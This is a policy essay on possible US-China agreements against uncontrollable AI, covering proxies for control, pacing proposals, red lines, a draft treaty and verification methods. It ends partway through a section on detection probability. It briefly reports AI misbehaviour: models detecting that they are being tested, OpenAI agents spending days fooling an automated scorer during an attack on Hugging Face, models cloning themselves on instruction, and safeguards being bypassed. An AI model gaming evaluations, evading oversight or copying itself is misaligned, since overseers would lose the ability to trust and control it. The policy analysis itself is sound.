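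Washington's actions are more mixed than its slogans suggest. Rendall and colleagues note that it has loosened export controls on powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, which makes little sense in an all-out race with China. They also say the administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human goals. That is a little harsh, since the White House Accord includes a request that companies monitor their models for misalignment, and Treasury Secretary Bessent wants human judgment to stay in command. But neither would stop a company from building an uncontrollable system.

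*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make itself resilient enough to avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This is prudent because it helps whether or not diplomacy succeeds. But resilience could weaken the case for restraint. In the illustration, halving the harm from losing control, from 90 to 45, would raise the threshold for holding back from 10% to 18%, and a government that felt better protected might take more risks.

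### What China has at stake

China's leaders talk less about winning and more about keeping AI under human control. Rendall and colleagues find that, at least in public, China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that Americans had created and promoted almost all of the story that China was trying to do so.

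Public statements are limited evidence, since a government racing in secret would be unlikely to announce it. Some Chinese companies are openly ambitious. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, set out a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. But the Chinese state has not necessarily adopted Alibaba's goal.

China's ruling party has its own reason to avoid AI systems it cannot control. The Chinese government checks what chatbots may say before the public can use them, so it would have little use for a far more powerful AI that it could not correct. Restraint may also set China back less than Americans expect. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that China has built the world's most extensive AI regulations without dramatically slowing innovation.

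China, however, is behind the United States, and by Roussel and colleagues' reasoning, the country that is behind has more to gain by cutting corners. An agreement that froze the present gap could also look like a way of keeping China behind. Chinese leaders would probably want something in return for agreeing, such as access to safety methods. The Carnegie Endowment expects both countries to gain from sharing these methods, because the next breakthrough in AI testing or safety could come from either.

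### What other countries have at stake

Most countries have no frontier developer and cannot win the race, but they would suffer if someone else lost control. In the illustration, if one state raced alone with a 20% chance of losing control, a bystander would lose 18 on average, leaving aside any benefits it might receive. Bystanders therefore have a stronger interest in restraint than either of the racing states does.

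Bystander countries may also gain from AI that others build. Abraham and colleagues include this in their model as the benefit to the country that comes second, which can still use the technology once it spreads. A bystander that put the danger at 5% would favour letting the race go ahead if it expected to gain more than about 4.7 from a success. At 20%, it would need to gain more than 22.5, over twice the winner's prize. A government that expected the winner to use its power against other countries would need an even larger gain.

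In their submissions to the UN's dialogue on AI, governments have so far put building AI capacity ahead of safety, which fits the lower estimate of danger better. This doesn't necessarily mean they think the danger is small, because they may see loss of control as beyond their influence. Countries without frontier developers could support a ban on uncontrollable systems and still put capacity first, as long as the ban let them use and adapt controllable ones.

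## What would an agreement against uncontrollable systems forbid?

An agreement could most obviously forbid building any AI system that its developer cannot reliably correct or shut down, but nobody could apply that rule, because no accepted test shows whether a system fits the description. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that assessing loss of control is still more a matter of prediction than of empirical science. A model could behave worse than it does in any test. Some models also detect that they are being tested. Mentions of this appeared so often in the output of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that Apollo Research concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

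Negotiators therefore need a measurable substitute that tends to go with a lack of control. If the substitute is broad, the agreement will ban many harmless systems, and if it is narrow, the agreement will allow some dangerous ones. The choice also affects who would sign. In the earlier illustration with two states, a country had less reason to race if it could still profit from controllable systems, so each harmless system banned makes the agreement harder to accept.

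### Four substitutes for a test of control

| Substitute | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large training runs, before they start | Dangerous models that need less compute; improvements made after training |
| Tested capabilities | Known dangerous abilities, however the developer produced them | Abilities that testers fail to bring out or that a model hides |
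| Share of AI research done by AI | Progress too fast for people to check | A dangerous model that people designed themselves |
| Developer's failure to show control | Dangers that nobody thought to test for | Weak arguments that satisfy a lenient reviewer |

A compute limit caps the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model. Inspectors can apply it before training begins, whereas nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do until it exists. For this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) chose a compute limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, though they would have preferred to limit capabilities. But compute doesn't directly measure whether a model can be controlled, since a smaller model might disobey its operators even if a huge one obeys. A fixed limit also becomes less effective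 as researchers learn to get the same ability from fewer calculations.

An agreement could instead name certain abilities and forbid any model that has them. Researchers can already test for some of the skills that a loss of control would require, such as self-copying and resisting shutdown. But the developer has to build the model before anyone can test it, and a reassuring result may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* cites a competition that found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products, whose developers had presumably tested them before release.

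Limiting the share of AI research that AI does would address the fear that new models will arrive faster than people can check them. An introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self improvement* calls this the biggest question in the debate about slowing AI down. That share is hard to define. It could mean the proportion of code that AI writes, the hours of human work it replaces, or how much faster a company advances as a result, and one company could score high on the first and low on the last. Amodei points out that AI companies have used models for years on routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, but he considers it dangerous for a model to build its successor with no human intervention or understanding. A rule would have to set a limit somewhere between the two, and scientists are still working on ways to measure where a company stands.

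The fourth substitute shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which may not proceed without a convincing argument, known as a safety case, that it can keep the system under control. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make such a case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to make judgements with no principled basis while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies could end up carrying on as before with the reviewers' approval. He also thinks a rule that only blocks the release of dangerous models acts too late. An agreement could address this by requiring the safety case before training, but that would leave his first objection unanswered.

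What an agreement forbids would depend heavily on its standard of proof. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk, but Anthropic's report did not make METR confident of that. Those models would have passed a review that accepted a best guess but not one that required confidence. Under the stricter standard, the fourth substitute comes close to a ban on all frontier development.

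### Pacing

The mildest proposal, *Pacing the Frontier*, forbids nothing. The 1,171 AI company employees who signed it in July 2026 asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time", so people could sign without believing that it was needed yet. This helps explain why the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI as well as much more worried people, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who added a comment that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race.

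People who favour pacing disagree about what it means. For Amodei, it means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this, without halting training or technical progress. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as controlling when AI systems above a specified level of capability appear. A company that finished its safety work quickly could satisfy the first definition without slowing down, whereas delay is the purpose of the second. Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that if nobody works out the details now, policymakers will turn to a flawed version later.

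Amodei's plan of September 2026 has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

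The third step is the only one that involves China, and it is the vaguest. Amodei does explain why he wants to slow down now, even though he thought calls to do so in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from studying them longer. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

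His November outline for American legislation is more specific. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models. The government could block any release, internal use or training run that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

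The outline's most original rule is a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The rule depends on dates and on what the company uses the model for, so no one would have to measure AI's share of research. Someone would still have to decide which models were "significantly" more capable, and a company could try to avoid the wait by releasing a series of improvements that were not significant individually.

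A waiting period would suit an international agreement fairly well, because neither country would have to give up a model or stop selling one. But it would apply to work done inside companies, which is hardest for outsiders to see.

### What Anthropic has delayed

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants the time to improve its alignment work and to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic has also paused some model launches. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for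 research on improving future models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay will have much less effect than his description suggests. The table gives its median estimates. The last row is from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), and the other rows are from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

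| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of fastest progress | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months before the same two points |
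| A 15% cap on the compute a company spends on improving capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year before AI-driven research sets off an explosion in capabilities |

The six-week wait amounts to a delay of only a few days because only pretraining stops. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods, so the model will presumably benefit from better techniques when its training starts. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The figures for the longer wait are too high, because they rest on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement to a model.

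The AI Futures Project wants a pause, so it has some reason to find milder measures inadequate. Even so, it calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible", and its reasoning about the pretraining delay is convincing. Larsen and Dean's cap would go much further. Their sample disclosure shows a company spending 64% of its compute on improving capabilities. To meet the cap, the company would have to cut that by about three-quarters and move the freed compute to customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean consider even the year this would gain insufficient, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

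Some people doubt that Anthropic's calls for restraint are sincere. Scientific American noted that an earlier proposal for a pause came days after the company confidentially filed to go public. The training delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because Anthropic announced it less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when new shareholders might have objected. But a voluntary delay by one company is weak evidence of whether it would accept a binding limit on the same terms as a Chinese rival.

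### Shared warning signs and brakes

Shlomit Wagman, who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering, proposes a pact for governments that do not trust each other. In Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, she argues that the two countries should not negotiate how fast AI may advance, but when to brake. They would agree in advance on warning signs such as these:

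- AI systems rapidly taking over more of the research on AI
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- a sharp move towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual growth in a developer's use of compute
- development methods that leave people much less able to see what autonomous systems are doing

If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or stop specified development steps before it arrived. This brake combines three of the four substitutes, so a developer that kept one measure low could still trigger another. It is also stricter than Amodei's waiting period in one respect, because it can stop development altogether.

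The Hugging Face attack would have been a good test of such a pact. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool an automated scorer, which clearly fits the second warning sign. Yet the pact would have had no effect until OpenAI understood what its agents were doing, and Wagman does not say which steps OpenAI would then have had to stop. Two rivals could also easily disagree about what counts as "faster than safeguards". Negotiators would have to replace that phrase with numbers, which is hard. Growth in compute use, for example, is difficult to interpret because a company also needs more chips when it gains many customers.

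### The red lines from Beijing

The pact would slow developers down as they approached a danger. The scientists who met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing in March 2024 proposed red lines that no AI system should ever cross. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five and allows for others.

| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | Could testers check it? |
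|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Copying, yes; improvement, only partly |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence unduly | Hardly, because "unduly" has no measure |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction | Largely, by comparing people who have the model's help with people who do not |
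| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm | Largely, on simulated networks |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | Least of all, because a model that succeeds would pass the test |

The two red lines that are easiest to test, on weapons and cyberattacks, mostly concern damage rather than control. The line on copying concerns control and can also be tested. BGR, a technology news site, described trials at Fudan University in which researchers told two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to clone themselves. Over ten trials, the models produced separate working copies in 50% and 90% of cases. The models were following instructions, so the trials do not show a model escaping of its own accord, but the red line is about what a system is able to do.

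If taken literally, an agreement on these terms would be violated as soon as it took effect. The two models in the Fudan trials are old, and anyone can still download them. The British AI Security Institute found that two OpenAI models could break into its hardest simulated network unaided, which suggests that models already in use may have crossed the cyberattack line too, at least with their safeguards off. Governments would have to choose between withdrawing these models and moving the lines. A line on copying might need to specify that a system could survive on its own afterwards, for instance by paying for computers and avoiding detection. A line drawn there would be closer to the real danger but harder to test.

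IDAIS also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. Countries would register large models and training runs, and a country would have access to global markets only if its domestic rules passed an international audit. Six months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice, added that developers should make their case to their own country's authorities. A company might show its own government evidence that it would never show a foreign one, but governments would then have to trust each other's reviewers.

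*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account on the website of the research group FAR.AI, says that senior Chinese officials who met the scientists in Beijing were enthusiastic about the statement. Their enthusiasm was not a commitment, but it suggests that they did not find the subject unacceptable.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, went much further than any of these proposals. Their November 2025 draft would stop nearly all progress in general-purpose AI, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

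The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the treaty would set numerical limits that inspectors can check, and presume that anyone who broke them without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ calculations | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ calculations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |
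| Other runs above 10²² | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve them on site |
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |

Training a leading model now takes about 10²⁷ calculations, a thousand times the upper limit. The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. That many chips would take about a week to reach 10²² calculations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a banned training run on undeclared chips would be slow but possible.

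Better training methods would soon undermine those limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer could match today's 10²⁴ run with about 4 × 10²² calculations, which 16 H100s could finish in under a month. The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered computers, and the design of better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish research in the prohibited category. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to keep the compute limits meaningful. Their reasoning is sound up to a point, but restricting research makes the treaty much more intrusive because ideas are far easier to hide than data centres.

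The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its executive council, each with a veto. A technical body could change the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If sanctions and other pressure failed, the draft would allow members to sabotage or even attack a project to build superintelligence in any country, including one that had never signed.

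Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready for this, and describe six stages that could lead up to it:

1. The two leaders make a joint declaration, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. Their governments open secure channels, make confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential systems, and give notice of major training runs.
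3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to solve alignment, while governments prepare for the effects of superintelligence on jobs and the balance of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is a small part of the second stage. Neither government has promised to give notice of training runs.

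The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to do much AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could, a treaty would also have to control how people ran them, which would require more invasive inspection. Amodei says AI has been speeding up AI research considerably since about the summer of 2026, so the draft is now out of date in an important way. As written, it would let companies keep running the models that speed up this research, and it would have let OpenAI keep the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

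### Is a halt too much, or is anything less too little?

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes careful developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how well companies and governments do their work, so they should do it properly and take the time it needs.

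Other opponents of a pause worry about what would follow it. Leicht thinks that halting and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a forum post by wolajacy (2026), argues that investor momentum drives much of the present progress, so a pause would probably end the boom and make it very hard to restart. Wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

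Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear strange because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters say. She thinks stopping AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with stopping it too little. That holds if the chance of catastrophe is substantial, but someone who thinks the chance is tiny could reasonably care more about delayed medicines.

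Some critics think pacing is too weak because of how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States cannot do it alone. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China agreement without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They also reject waiting until the danger is clearer, because nobody can tell in advance which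 training run will be dangerous.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wants to lead the field so that others copy its safety practices, but that its lead also pushes them to go faster. If those practices are still inadequate, as he believes, getting others to copy them does not justify the added speed.

The two camps are closer on feasibility than they appear, since Scher and colleagues agree that governments would not accept a halt today. They disagree mainly about how long a delay would need to be. Amodei thinks a year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. No experiment has settled this. A government that shares Amodei's estimate could reasonably accept a waiting period and conditional brakes,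 but one that shares Lifland's would need a limit that could last for many years.

They could still support the same first steps. Lifland backs Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and calls the waiting period promising but too short. An agreement could start with a 90-day wait and advance notice of large training runs, and set a date for deciding whether to lengthen the wait. If safety researchers had made little progress by then, Amodei's reasoning would support a longer wait.

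## How could countries check that others keep such an agreement?

A government that agrees to a 90-day wait or a limit on training needs to know whether its rival is doing the same. Asked in an interview whether the United States would consider a pause if AI's risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might carry on, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Whether checks could reassure him depends on what the agreement limits. Within a few years, inspectors could probably check a ban on very large training runs. They would have much more trouble finding small hidden projects or telling what research a company's AI is doing.

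### Why large training runs are hard to hide

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a data centre. China's SMIC also makes some advanced chips, so a full count would need Chinese cooperation.

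Once running, the chips turn a great deal of electricity into heat. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts (MW). They fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers, which very few buildings of that size have.

Many people also know about these projects. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted the contributors that developers had named for three older models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists leave out most of the people who build data centres and supply parts. The numbers could fall as AI does more of the work, though people would still have to install the chips.

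None of this shows what the chips are calculating. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing beside a computer learns almost nothing about its work without special tools. Baker and colleagues therefore break the problem into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

- The company really did the work it reported.
- That work complied with the rules.
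- The known data centres did no large-scale work that the company left out.
- There are no large hidden data centres.

A cheat will choose whichever claim is easiest to fake, so a system of checks is only about as good as its weakest part.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a paper on how the United States and China could check each other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Broadly, oversight-based methods rely on people who inspect and ask questions, proof-based methods on evidence that a computer can test, and infrastructure-based methods on chips, meters and cables.

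| Group | Method | Claim it checks | Access it needs | Secrets it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Inspectors and auditors in AI companies | Records are true and complete | Offices, records, staff | Code, plans, possibly the model | Ready, given permission |
| Oversight | Whistleblowers and interviews | Any promise | Private meetings with staff | Little, if both sides agree the questions | Ready, but of unknown reliability |
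| Oversight | National intelligence | Any promise | None that the other side grants | Potentially anything | In use |
| Proof | Repeating samples of a training run | The run happened as declared | Code, data and saved stages of the model, on a secure computer | All of those, if the computer leaks | Needs research |
| Proof | Cryptographic proof | The declared program ran on the declared data | The proof alone | Very little | Not ready for frontier training |
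| Infrastructure | Counting and tracking chips | Chips are where the owner says | Factories and data centres | Locations of data centres | Ready by hand, but not remotely |
| Infrastructure | Power meters and other sensors | How much computing took place | Servers | Little | Meters exist; interpreting them needs research |
| Infrastructure | Taps on network cables | What work the chips did | Cables between chips | Data passing between chips | Needs research and new hardware |
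| Infrastructure | Security features inside chips | Which program and data a chip used | Chips that both sides trust | Little, unless someone hacks them | Exists, but probably hackable |
| Infrastructure | Limits on data flow between groups of chips | The chips cannot join a large training run | Cables, but no code | Almost none | Probably needs small changes to existing equipment |

Oversight by inspectors and auditors could start sooner than other checks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes similar inspectors for AI laboratories and data centres. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes grading audits by "assurance level", so that a government would know how far it could rely on a favourable report.

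Inspections by a rival country are harder, because no company wants that country's inspectors to read its code. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that an AI system could screen the code and report to the inspectors only whether the code breaks a rule. The inspectors would still have to make sure that the company had shown the system all of its code and that nobody had fooled the system.

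Whistleblowers could report almost any kind of cheating, but a government might watch its engineers closely. Baker and colleagues suggest that each country regularly send relevant staff to a building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so nobody could tell who had talked. Scher also suggests offering money and asylum for the whistleblower's family. The American financial regulator already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. These measures might not work against a small, loyal team that knew little outside its own tasks.

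Proof-based methods try to confirm a claim without revealing the secrets behind it. In the simplest version, a company saves copies of its model at regular stages during training. Inspectors pick some of those copies at random, repeat the training from each one to the next saved copy, and check whether they get roughly the same result. They do this on a computer that both countries guard. The inspectors supply the computer and make sure it runs their tests. The inspected country controls what information leaves the room, which may be only a "yes" or a "no". Building a computer that two rivals both trust would be difficult.

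With cryptography, one party can run an agreed program on its own private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, as Lawfare explains. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University, also favours this approach in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. But the calculations in frontier training are still too large for such proofs to be practical.

Infrastructure-based checks begin with finding the chips. Inspectors can count them and install cameras to check that they aren't moved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also describes chips that could prove their own location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The weakness is that someone who extracted the secret key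 that identifies a chip could make another machine reply in its place.

Many AI chips also have a feature called confidential computing, which can run an approved program without exposing the data. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot test with Anthropic. The feature may be secure enough for a company that wants to cooperate, but a hostile government would attack it much harder. Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own and its competitor AMD's versions in 2024 alone. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive, since four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

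Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can add them to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. It doesn't address undeclared data centres.

Limiting the connections between chips is a cruder method, but it may be more useful at first. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas sending text to customers takes very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each set and a very slow one to the outside. Each set could still run a model that answers questions but would be almost useless for a large training run, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

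Baker and colleagues combine methods like these into six layers. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) and three on equipment (features inside chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters). The team thinks each layer could eventually check a whole agreement by itself, so the others could still do so if one failed. They also warn that a determined country could probably get around the three equipment-based layers until researchers make substantial progress.

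Estimates of when such a system could be ready depend partly on how much access countries allow. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking AI in data centres seems possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart found that most methods needed years of research, but that physical access could often make up for missing technology. A government that refused to let inspectors in would therefore have to wait longer for an agreement others could trust.

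### Counting the compute in one data centre

Suppose an agreement bans any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors visit a data centre that declares 10,000 H100s and says it mostly answers customers' questions. They would see rows of humming cabinets that look the same whatever the chips are doing. The check might go like this, with invented figures for the company's work:

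1. The inspectors count the chips, compare the serial numbers with the factories' records and leave sealed cameras behind.
2. They read the power meters. At 10 MW, the site uses about 2.6 × 10¹³ joules of energy in 30 days.
3. They multiply the energy by the number of calculations that the chips do per joule. If that is 4 × 10¹¹, the site did about 1.04 × 10²⁵ calculations.
4. The company reports what it did, and the inspectors repeat random samples on the secure computer. If the company had invented 10% of the samples, 20 random picks would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them.
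5. They subtract the reported work from the total.

| One month at the site | Calculations |
|---|---|
| Estimate from the power meters | 10.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Reported: answering customers | 8.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Reported: permitted small training runs | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Unexplained | 0.5 × 10²⁴ |

The unexplained half would not be enough for a banned run, but the estimate in the third step is uncertain. The number of calculations per joule depends on the type of work, the temperature and how worn the chips are. If the inspectors' figure could be 10% too high or too low, the unexplained amount could range from less than zero to about 1.5 × 10²⁴, so they could not tell whether the company had trained a banned model.

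Honest companies could also fail this test. Inefficient software makes chips do less useful work for the power they draw, which looks like secret computing. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors help companies become more efficient, perhaps with compensation. They also point out that a dishonest company might fake a training record well enough to pass when inspectors repeat the training, so inspectors could pick a false sample to check and still not recognise it as false.

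Small amounts of hidden computing can also add up. A company that hid 5 × 10²³ calculations every month would have enough for a banned run after two months. It could also split a run between several data centres, which is one reason to limit the flow of data between groups of chips.

A higher ceiling would make checking much easier. If the ceiling were 10²⁶, a company that hid 10% of this site's work would need about eight years to complete one banned run. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for checking or limiting AI, four of which set ceilings, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The choice of ceiling may matter more than the choice of meter.

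### Sites that nobody declared

Careful accounting at known data centres can't detect a banned run that takes place somewhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten think checks would fail this way first. The descriptions in the table come from their work. The times are estimates that assume H100s running at 40% of their top speed.

| Chips at the site | What might give it away | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
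|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very hard to hide, but not impossible | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on a small building | 3 days | 9 to 10 months |
| 1,000 | Coolers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | Almost nothing; it fits in a shipping container | 9 to 10 months | 79 years |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre in the sample above 10 MW, or about 10,000 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. This is a single public study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But nobody had tried to hide the data centres in the test, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

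Countries could also check sales records. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Most of those probably have innocent owners, but a million chips would be enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. If factories reported every new chip, the number of untraced chips could not grow, and the existing ones would gradually become obsolete.

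A treaty could make searching easier. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. No country has used this power, perhaps because accusing another government is politically risky. Nuclear arms treaties since the 1970s have also forbidden the parties to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of monitoring.

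According to AI Frontiers, inspectors could make it as hard to train a model unnoticed as to get a plane off a runway without air traffic control seeing it. The comparison is reasonable for a known data centre with inspectors inside, but too optimistic for a country that has secretly kept 10,000 chips in an old factory.

The problem gets worse as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could then train it in a month. Checks on training alone can therefore work for a few years, but probably not for decades.

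### AI research and copied models

Research is much harder to observe than training. Scher cites a study of the new techniques behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of these techniques with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and some of the most important improvements show their value only at scale. A secret team might find a promising method unnoticed, but then have to risk detection by running a larger test. Scher also guesses that making such research a crime would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its former level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls this figure speculative.

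If AI systems do the research themselves, inspectors lose one of their best sources, people who might talk. To catch prohibited research by a model that a company has already declared, inspectors would have to know what the model was working on. An automatic filter could read its tasks and flag prohibited research, but a request to speed up a piece of software might be part of building a better AI or an ordinary job. But Scher notes that close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of scientists.

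Amodei's proposed waiting period has the same problem, because a power meter can't show what a company is using a new model for. Inspectors would need complete records of who used the model and for what, or an embedded evaluator who could see those records.

Copying is even harder to reverse. A trained model is a computer file, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for work that uses thousands of chips over several months, and they say that power sensors would probably miss a small operation. The best protection is to keep the file from leaving. A slow connection would help here too, because a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to transfer at one megabyte per second.

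### How likely must detection be?

Checks can discourage cheating even if they often miss it. Suppose a country gains G by cheating if nobody notices, and pays a penalty P if someone does. If the chance of detection is d, cheating does not pay on average when:

(1 − d)G ≤ dP

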